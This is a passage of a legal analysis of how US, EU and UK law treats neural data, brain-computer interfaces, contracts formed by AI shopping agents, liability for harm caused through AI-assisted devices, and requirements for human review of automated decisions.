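The exemptions leave out many of the people with the most at stake. Vermont's act does not apply to health information that HIPAA protects or to most organisations that HIPAA regulates, and Montana exempts HIPAA-regulated entities and some clinical research. The man with the robotic arm, as a patient or research participant, would probably have to rely on health privacy and research rules. The state laws protect someone who buys a headband online more than they protect him. The exemptions make some sense because hospitals already have privacy duties, but they leave the new statutes mostly regulating devices that give their users little or no physical power to act.

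Enforcement depends heavily on public officials. In Vermont, only the attorney general can enforce S.71, and until the end of June 2029 a company may get 60 days to correct a violation that the attorney general considers curable. The legislature wrote that it would consider letting consumers sue if the attorney general lacked the resources to enforce the act. Guido Girardi, who took Emotiv to court himself in Chile, could not have sued under it. An Illinois bill, HB 5179, would let individuals sue and would presume at least $10,000 in damage from an unlawful transfer of neural data, according to Cooley's survey.

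### Vermont's Act 101 and "consciousness bypass"

Vermont's other neurotechnology statute began as an attempt to regulate how devices affect people's decisions. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), known as H.814, originally contained definitions, consent rules for neural data and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It also gave consumers the remedies available under the state's consumer protection law.

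Under the bill's most unusual clause, a manufacturer could not allow its brain-computer interface (BCI) to "bypass the conscious decision making" of a person without specific written consent. The bill defined conscious decision making as a deliberate decision made with awareness and intention. The person had to consent to each category of action that the device performed. The person, a guardian or a surrogate could withdraw consent at any time. Consent obtained through a "consciousness bypass" did not count.

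This clause is more directly relevant to human-AI hybrids than anything in the six privacy laws. When the robotic arm's software infers that the man wants the cup and completes the reach, he has chosen to pick up the cup but may not have chosen the arm's path or speed. The clause would have required the manufacturer to ask him, before any accident, which of those choices he was willing to leave to the machine. The resulting record could have helped a court determine what he had agreed to.

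The bill's drafting was inconsistent, however. It defined "consciousness bypass" as manipulating brain activity with electrical or optical stimuli without the person's awareness, but its main prohibition referred to bypassing conscious decision making and did not mention stimulation. A court could have read the prohibition broadly, to cover a brain-controlled arm that only reads brain signals, or narrowly, to cover only devices that stimulate the brain. A closed-loop stimulator for Parkinson's disease that adjusts itself without the patient noticing seems to meet the definition of a consciousness bypass, but the prohibition may not have covered it. The prohibition applied only to BCIs, which the bill defined as devices that let a user interact with a computer by brain activity alone, and the patient never uses the stimulator to control anything.

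Consent would also have solved only part of the responsibility problem. The visitor with the broken wrist signed nothing, so the man's agreement with the manufacturer could not settle her claim. A signed form might even have hurt him, because the manufacturer could have argued that he had accepted the risk of automatic movements. A person who depends on such an arm may sign whatever the manufacturer requires.

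Supporters valued the clause anyway. Pauzauskie (2026), a neurologist, told legislators that refusing to recognise consent obtained through a bypass was a "profound and necessary safeguard". The state's chief data and AI officer seems to have been less convinced. According to Citizen Portal's *Vermont committee hears testimony on H.814 neurological rights* (2026), an AI-generated summary labelled as possibly containing errors, he recommended protecting neural data under existing health-data frameworks and leaving alone speculative technologies that send input to the brain. Some future devices are speculative, but deep brain stimulators already send input to patients' brains.

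The House removed the clause, together with the definitions, consent rules and penalties. It also replaced a right to "cognitive liberty", from Ienca and Andorno's list, with a right to nondiscrimination in neurotechnology, which is closer to the Neurorights Foundation's list. The Vermont General Assembly enacted the shortened bill as Act 101, and the governor signed it on 18 May 2026. It recognises that each individual has six rights:

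- mental and neural data privacy
- freedom of thought
- nondiscrimination in the development and use of neurotechnologies
- the right to change a decision about neurotechnology, and to choose the means of changing it
- protection from neurotechnological interventions of the mind, and from unauthorised access to or manipulation of brain activity
- protection from unauthorised changes to mental functions critical to personality

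The act, which Cooley calls a study bill, defines none of these terms, imposes no specific duties on companies and provides no remedy. But it requires the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to propose definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027, so the bypass clause could return.

Doctors were less sure that it was harmless. Barnard (2026), writing for the Vermont Medical Society, asked legislators to remove the rights or limit them to unregulated consumer products. As written, they could apply to routine brain scans, epilepsy tests and monitoring during surgery. She also asked whether a patient could sue for an injunction, or for a declaration that a doctor had violated the new rights, even though the bill created no enforcement mechanism. The legislature did not change the scope or the wording in response. Vermont therefore has an enforceable privacy act that largely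 excludes hospitals, and a declaration of rights that might apply to them but has no obvious means of enforcement.

### Neural data at work

California's AB 1883, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026, is stricter. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) prohibits employers from using AI-based workplace surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data or to recognise, infer or predict emotional states, even if the employee consents. Disregarding consent suits a workplace, where employees can face consequences for refusing a request from the boss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) that people should not have to trade privacy for a job.

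The statute copies the consumer law's definition, so peripheral signals count and the wristband qualifies. It sets no effective date, but California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

"Workplace surveillance tool" is defined very broadly as any system that collects employee data by means other than direct observation by a person. The definition doesn't require the employer to be spying. Suppose a warehouse lets a worker steer a lifting machine with a nerve-reading wristband, and AI software interprets the signals. If the employer's system collects those signals, the literal wording seems to prohibit it, even if the worker likes the wristband. A disabled employee who relies on a workplace BCI could face the same problem. A court might avoid that result by reading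 "surveillance" in its ordinary sense.

The safety provision is also unclear. Under it, the section does not prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as permission to monitor a lorry driver's brainwaves for fatigue. A worker could argue that the closing words allow only tools that collect no neural data. A separate exemption covers some aircraft and defence work where federal law or a federal contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

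The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that Senate amendments removed workers' right to sue. The final text still provides that an employee may recover a penalty, probably so the money can go to them when an official brings the case.

### Whether to regulate the source or the use

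All of these definitions start with where data comes from. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), José M. Muñoz argues that legislators should instead regulate how brain data is used. He is concerned partly with basic researchers, who have to collect and share recordings under definitions that vary by state. Muñoz contributed to an amicus brief, a court submission by non-parties, supporting Girardi in the Chilean case. That case fits his argument fairly well, because Girardi objected to what Emotiv did with recordings he had chosen to make.

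The wristband is a better argument for regulating use, because its signals are just as intimate in Connecticut, whose law does not cover peripheral nerves, as in a state whose law does. Victory likewise advises legislators to specify which uses or outcomes worry them. In *Beyond neural data*, Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) argue for protection against inferences about people's mental states and health, whatever technology is used to make them. Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in rules that do not single out its products, though this does not make the argument wrong.

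One argument for source-based rules is that an inspector can establish whether a headset records brainwaves but may struggle to discover what a company later did with the data. Another is that a recording may reveal more than it was made to capture. Pauzauskie told legislators that a severely depressed patient's neural data may contain markers of suicidality before a crisis occurs. It makes sense to require consent at the time of recording if nobody yet knows what a later AI model could extract.

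Colorado's rule is use-based, but it covers neural data only when the data is used for identification, and hardly anyone uses neural data that way. Vermont's rule on consumer health data is better because it covers any personal data that a company uses to identify a health condition. It would cover the wristband's signals if they were used to detect Parkinson's disease, even though they come from peripheral nerves. A stronger law would probably require consent at the time of collection for recordings that are hard to interpret in advance, and also directly limit harmful uses of any data. Manipulating the user is an obvious use to limit, and H.814's bypass clause was an attempt to do so.

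### Responsibility for acts done through a device

The six privacy laws regulate how companies collect, use, sell, secure and delete information, and none allocates responsibility for what a person does through a device. Montana's definition of neurotechnology includes devices that alter the nervous system's responses, but the law's duties still concern data. Vermont lets consumers question some automated decisions that companies make about them, such as those about housing, but this does not cover acts a person performs with a machine. Act 101 mentions manipulation of brain activity but does not specify who would be liable for its results. If an arm built by a fully compliant manufacturer broke a visitor's wrist, ordinary negligence and product liability law would decide who pays.

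The privacy laws could still affect the evidence in such a case. Under Vermont's act, consumers can obtain their personal data and the inferences a company has drawn from it. For a consumer device within the act, that might include a record of the software's estimate of what the user wanted. But deletion rights might lead the company to erase that record if the user withdrew consent after an accident, unless a duty to preserve evidence applied first.

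The injured person has no right to access someone else's recording. However, Vermont's act has an exception for complying with subpoenas, so a company could not refuse to produce the log merely by citing the act.

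## Laws on contracts made and harm caused through AI systems

American lawyers wrote rules for purchases by software long before anyone sold an AI agent. In the 1990s, a carmaker's computer could order parts from a supplier's computer, but it was unclear whether an order no human had seen could form a contract. The rules that settled this now also cover a shopper's AI agent, largely because their drafters defined the software broadly.

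### Electronic agents in American law

The main text on contracts made through AI systems is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute for US states that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action", wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent that makes purchases while its user sleeps easily meets this definition. If the agent fills a basket and waits for the user to press the button, the user makes the purchase herself.

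Section 9 makes an electronic record "attributable to a person if it was the act of the person". That sounds circular, but the Commissioners clarify in the official comment that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent the person uses, which they call a tool. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The intention that contract law normally requires comes from programming and using the machine.

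The shopper, however, did not program her software. The comment on section 9 mentions "the person operating or programing the machine" as if one person did both, while the introduction to the act refers to binding "the user of the machine". Binding the user is the better reading, because the shop dealt with her account and does not know who built her software. The Commissioners foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition. They left open whether a user should still be responsible for every result once her tool becomes unpredictable.

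The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2004), is similar to UETA but less detailed. Under the act, the use of electronic agents does not by itself invalidate a contract, provided that their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act contains no test for attribution. States that enact UETA may apply it in place of the federal rule, so the federal rule probably matters most in New York, which has not enacted UETA.

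### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The General Assembly has recommended the law to states, but it has no legal force until a state enacts it. It expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input.

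Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attribution, for example by accepting a marketplace's rules. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Under the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known what the system was doing, and cannot escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

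UNCITRAL's Model Law suits AI agents better than UETA does because UNCITRAL assumed that an outside company often runs the system and that the contracting parties have little control over its programming. The Model Law still attributes the system's actions to the user, but it leaves intact any claim the user has against the company. It also separates attribution from liability, so a court that has decided who placed an order must still consult other law on whether that person has to pay.

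Article 8, on unexpected actions, is optional because some delegates thought existing contract law was enough. It starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. The other party loses the right to rely on an action only if two conditions hold:

- the user "could not reasonably have expected the action"
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

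The article protects sellers as well as buyers. If a shop's pricing software offered a laptop for the price of a mouse mat, a customer who realised this was a glitch could not hold the shop to that price.

### The forty cartridges

Suppose the shopper lives in a state with UETA. Her AI agent and the shop's website are both electronic agents, so they probably made a contract overnight. Her best counterargument is that she asked for ink for her own printer. The Commissioners' example of an attributable order comes from a computer programmed to buy "within particular parameters", and an order of ink for somebody else's printer arguably fell outside hers. A court might accept that, but the shop could not see her instruction, and treating software as a tool normally makes the user responsible for its mistakes.

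Section 10 lets an individual undo a contract that resulted from an error she made in dealing with another person's electronic agent, but only if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and have received no benefit from them. The shop cannot exclude this right in its terms, so a no-returns policy would not override it.

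But the section protects a shopper only if she herself types 40 when she means 4, not if her software makes the mistake. The Commissioners call the software's mistake a "system error" and leave it to the ordinary law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. If her vague instruction caused the mistake, the section still doesn't protect her, because she made that error in dealing with her own software, not the shop's. The Commissioners also hoped to encourage confirmation screens, but an AI agent can click straight through them.

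American contract law usually releases a party who alone was mistaken only if she did not bear the risk of the mistake and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. Holding her to the order for forty cartridges would be expensive for her but probably not unconscionable, so her case depends on what the shop should have noticed, as it would under Article 8. Forty is a lot for a household, and the shop's records may show that she has bought ink for a different model for years. But perhaps no employee or program compared the order with those records. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when software acts for it, but left the matter to judges.

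Another difficulty is that she could never use Article 8 if the question is whether she could have expected some error, because everyone knows that AI agents sometimes order the wrong thing. The guide refers to the circumstances of the particular action, which gives her a better chance. However, the shop could exclude Article 8 in its terms, because the article applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise.

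Unless the shop should have spotted the mistake, she will probably bear the loss and have to try to recover it from the company offering the AI agent. Neither UETA nor the Model Law gives her a claim against that company. Her contract with the company might, although she probably accepted its standard terms without reading them.

Payment law adds little, since it mainly protects people from thieves. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses when someone else takes money from her account without actual authority and she gets no benefit. In this case, the buyer gave the software her login and told it to buy ink, so a bank could argue that she authorised the payment or that no other person was involved. Federal law also limits losses from unauthorised credit card use and lets cardholders dispute charges for goods the seller did not deliver as agreed, but this shop delivered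 what the AI agent ordered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer.

She would be better protected in the European Union, where consumers who buy ordinary goods online can usually withdraw from the purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The shop could not avoid this by declaring unopened cartridges non-returnable, and nobody would need to work out who caused the mistaken order.

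### California's AB 316 and the laws denying personhood

The visitor with the broken wrist made no contract with anyone, so these rules do not help her. If she sued in California, she could rely on AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

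Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The bill is simple, but its power is doubtful, because the California Senate Rules Committee's staff analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with the defence that the bill removes. The analysis described one attempt, in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. It also reported a warning that removing the defence could improve claimants' chances and lead to more lawsuits, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of any known case where the defence worked.

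A claimant has to prove her case, because AB 316 presumes neither negligence nor causation. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would exclude all evidence about the AI system, and the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which evidence remained available.

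That was fair to defendants, but it leaves much of the responsibility gap open. The developer of the arm's software cannot blame the software as an independent wrongdoer, but can still argue that no careful developer would have foreseen this movement. If the court agrees, the visitor's negligence claim against the developer fails.

AB 316 also applies to the man with the implant, because he "used" the AI system. He cannot plead that the arm acted autonomously, even though that may be close to the truth. He can still present evidence that he only wanted the cup, that he had no time to stop the arm and that the developer set its speed. The forbidden defence and the permitted evidence could rest on the same facts, so the outcome may depend a good deal on how his lawyer words the argument.

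In September 2026, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel was introducing a related bill. It would confirm that an AI system is not a person and that nobody can use an AI system to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). California's act, by contrast, concerns only civil claims.

Several states have addressed only AI personhood. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* lists Idaho, Utah and North Dakota. Tennessee's legislature passed SB 837 (JD Supra, *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026), and the governor signed it (AI Law Wiki, *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). A similar bill from Cody Maynard passed Oklahoma's House but seems to have stalled. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the state had little AI regulation,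 with a law on AI in schools among the few exceptions, and quoted Maynard on reviving some of his ideas.

Maynard wanted to make sure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", he said in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. Denying AI personhood only prevents a court from ordering the software itself to pay, an outcome Frankfurt Kurnit already thought unlikely. It does not identify which human or company should pay, and a carmaker sued over a crash could still argue that it had been careful.

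### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) changes what an injured person must prove and replaces a directive from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A robotic arm sold before then stays under the old rules, which did not mention software.

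Under the new Directive, software is a product, whether it is built into a device or runs in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that recital 13, part of the Directive's explanatory introduction, treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The visitor could therefore claim against the maker of the arm and the developer of its software without proving that either was careless. If both are liable, she can recover the full amount from either.

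She does have to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public has a right to expect. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its sale. That second factor answers part of Matthias's argument about the adaptive lift, since a manufacturer that sells a machine able to change its own behaviour can be liable for what it turns into. (The executive who missed his meeting would still get nothing, because lost time is not damage that the Directive covers.)

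Part of the gap remains because manufacturers keep one defence. They are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. Member states may remove this defence within limits, so liability may differ from country to country.

The larger change is to the rules of evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the technology is so complex that proving her case would be excessively difficult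 even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule partly settles who can demand the implant's recording. If the manufacturer holds the recording, the visitor can ask for it when she sues the manufacturer, although the court must consider confidentiality and the man's data protection rights. If the recording exists only on the man's device, the rule does not help her, because he is not a defendant in the product claim.

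Under the Directive, the manufacturer of a defective product remains fully liable to the injured person even if someone else's act contributed to the damage. If the arm was defective and the man also used it too close to his guest, she can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer. Whether the manufacturer can then recover part of it from him depends on national law. If the arm had injured the man himself, his carelessness could reduce his compensation.

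A patient whose tumour the radiologist missed could use the same rule against the developer. The doctor's signature on the report would not reduce the developer's liability, but the patient would have to show that the software was defective. Even good diagnostic software misses some tumours, so a single wrong label may not be enough. Recital 13 also excludes information from the meaning of "product", so the developer might argue that a label reading "harmless" is only information, like a mistake in a medical textbook. That argument seems weak for software whose whole function is to analyse a scan, but courts will have to decide what counts as information.

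The Directive allows only individuals to claim, and it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. As ActuIA points out, it does not cover money lost on an unwanted purchase. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand would therefore be liable without fault for an injury the agent causes, but not for the forty cartridges. The Directive also does not make the hospital liable without fault just for using the software. A claim against the hospital as deployer depends on national law, which usually requires fault.

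Member states had to write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The deadline matters to claimants because an individual cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite a statute that plainly conflicts with it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

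The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. It would have covered claims against deployers as well as developers, and any kind of damage that national law recognised, including some financial losses. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. They could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's output, once the claimant had shown that the defendant was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage.

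The Commission's explanatory recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then decided. This apparently rules out the patient, even though the hospital may have chosen badly or overworked its staff. The Commission reasoned that the harm in such cases can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than usual. This is unconvincing for a centaur workflow, because the patient would have to establish whether the radiologist would have caught the tumour without the software's label, and the radiologist herself may not know.

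The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The debate has since resumed. In October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) presented an interview with Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. Later that month, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over reviving AI liability rules.

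Stanciuc quotes a Green member of the Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". But product liability already covers an exploding charger without proof of fault. A better example for a new directive would be a careless deployer, or an AI agent that loses its user's money. If lawmakers revive the 2022 text, it would still not cover the radiologist's patient, because it excludes advice.

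## Laws that require a human decision-maker or excuse one

The European Commission excluded AI advice from its proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, because a human would make the final decision. Other laws require a person to take part when an organisation uses software to help decide whether to refuse a loan or dismiss an employee. The United Kingdom, by contrast, excuses the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car while an approved system drives. Both approaches depend on assumptions about what the person involved could have done, which lawmakers have examined much more carefully in some cases than in others.

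### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

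A company could try to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. Data protection authorities have tried to prevent this through guidance. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes EU guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK regulator likewise holds that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has merely rubber-stamped.

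The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a less obvious way around the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sends lenders a score predicting whether someone will repay. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

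The CJEU held that the score itself is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so that it plays a determining role. The German court that referred the case had said that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on that description. The judges set no threshold, so a lender that followed the score in 70% of cases could argue that the score was not a decision.

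The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as having made a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that can explain the calculation. It also makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national statute on scoring provided one.

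The ruling is useful for human-AI hybrids because its test is who decides in practice, whatever anyone's job title. But the evidence for that is ambiguous. A loan officer who nearly always agrees with the score may be deferring to it, or may have checked every file and found the score was right. The better the software, the more often a conscientious reviewer will agree with it. Green notes that some official guidance nevertheless treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, which could push reviewers to disagree for appearances.

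These rules do little for the patient whose tumour the radiologist missed. The hospital runs the software and makes the diagnosis, so no outside company is withholding the explanation. Even if a court found that the radiologist always followed the software's label, Article 22 would mainly offer the patient a human review of her case, which she has formally already had.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

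Green collected 41 laws, bills and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Seven required "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely. Together, those seven suggest that the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the software.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns much of this into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 concerns the provider, usually the developer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

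- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

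Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

Article 14 is unusual among statutes in naming automation bias, but the duty it attaches is weak. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not achieve much. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors a typical overseer catches. Enough time to read a scan properly probably matters more to the radiologist than a stop button. The "support" in Article 26 could include that time,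 but the text does not mention it.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The second group should include the radiologist's software.

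Once the duties apply, authorities can fine companies that ignore them, but the Act gives an injured person no claim for damages. A patient might still argue in a national court that a hospital that breached Article 26 was careless.

### California's rules on dismissals and clinical work

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies from 1 July 2027 and bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a human to corroborate the output. If that person finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use it for the decision.

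This gives the reviewer real power, but the act requires very little reviewing. The reviewer can corroborate the output with personnel files, interviews or the employee's work, but also with the data the system used. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her faulty scanner logged long idle periods. A manager who opens the log will see the same idle periods and can declare the output corroborated. The act does not require the manager to have any training or to spend a minimum amount of time on the review.

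The provisions on proof are stronger. The employer must tell the dismissed employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a human reviewed the decision, and she can ask for a description of the data about her. If the authorities bring a case and show that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because only the employer knows how it reached the decision.

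The penalty is $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the act themselves, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) included a right to sue and also covered "deactivation", which is how an app company cuts off a driver or courier. Legislators removed both and changed "worker" to "employee", so gig workers may fall outside the act. (The word "deactivation" survives in the clause on proof, apparently by mistake.)

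Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It too would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, as Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. It also covered hiring and promotion, according to HR Dive, and would have required employers to notify job applicants as well as employees, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to even the most innocuous tools. The 2026 act drops hiring and advance notice, requiring notice only after a decision. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the act over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

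California's legislature also passed AB 1979. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, the bill bars certain health facilities and provider offices from using AI to "independently perform a clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed professional. Newsom appears to have signed it, since *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) lists a new law that keeps licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings.

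The word "independently" limits the law's reach. A covered hospital that issued chest reports with no radiologist would probably break the law, but one whose radiologist agreed with a wrong label would not. Patients can count on a licensed person signing the report, but the quality of the reading is still a matter for malpractice law.

### The UK's user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". Driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision therefore do not qualify. Drivers who use them remain liable, and some have stood trial after crashes.

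Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the legal standard. The user-in-charge is a person in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the self-driving feature is on. On journeys that don't need a user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi ride, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems.

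While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. If the car hands back control when a careful and competent driver could no longer avoid a crash, she is also not guilty of the resulting offence. But she must remain fit to drive. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), she must hold a licence, be within the drink and drug limits, and stay awake in the driving seat. She may take her eyes off the road and use the car's built-in screen, but not her phone.

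She loses the immunity if she deliberately tampers with the car so that the feature runs where it is not authorised, and it does not cover unpaid tolls or bad parking after she has walked away. The more important exception follows a transition demand, the car's demand that she take control within a set period. It works as follows:

1. The car issues a demand that any lawful user, including a disabled one, can perceive.
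2. It keeps driving safely and legally during the transition period, which must be long enough for her to prepare and take over.
3. When the period ends, the car alerts her again and her immunity stops, even if she has not taken the wheel.
4. If she has not responded, the car must still deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping.

A user-in-charge keeps her immunity if an offence results from the car's failure to cope when she does not respond. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a defendant must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If she instead relies on the car's failure to cope, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

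The government can fine the company, order it to provide redress, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, but the company does not stand trial for careless driving in her place. A single traffic infraction is enough for suspension. Prosecutors can charge a company that misleads regulators about safety. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates people injured while an insured automated car is driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was at fault.

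No driver can use the immunity yet, because the government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles setting out how an authorised car should behave. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, announced a draft on 17 June and told Parliament to expect the final version in 2027. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self driving vehicles*. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

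The government has also not decided how long the transition period should be. UN rules on automated lane-keeping require at least ten seconds, which the Department for Transport calls a de facto international benchmark. A broader draft UN regulation on self-driving systems sets no minimum and would leave manufacturers to justify their own figure. The Department asked the public for evidence on how safely people resume control. The consultation on the draft principles, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves the handover to other rules.

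### Liability and the ability to intervene

Of these laws, the UK act comes closest to matching liability to a person's real ability to intervene. The user-in-charge is liable for the driving only after a warning she could perceive and a period in which to respond. In practice, though, ten seconds may be too short for someone absorbed in a film, and she may need the car's data to prove when the demand to take over came. The government can require companies to collect and share such data, but it has not yet settled the details.

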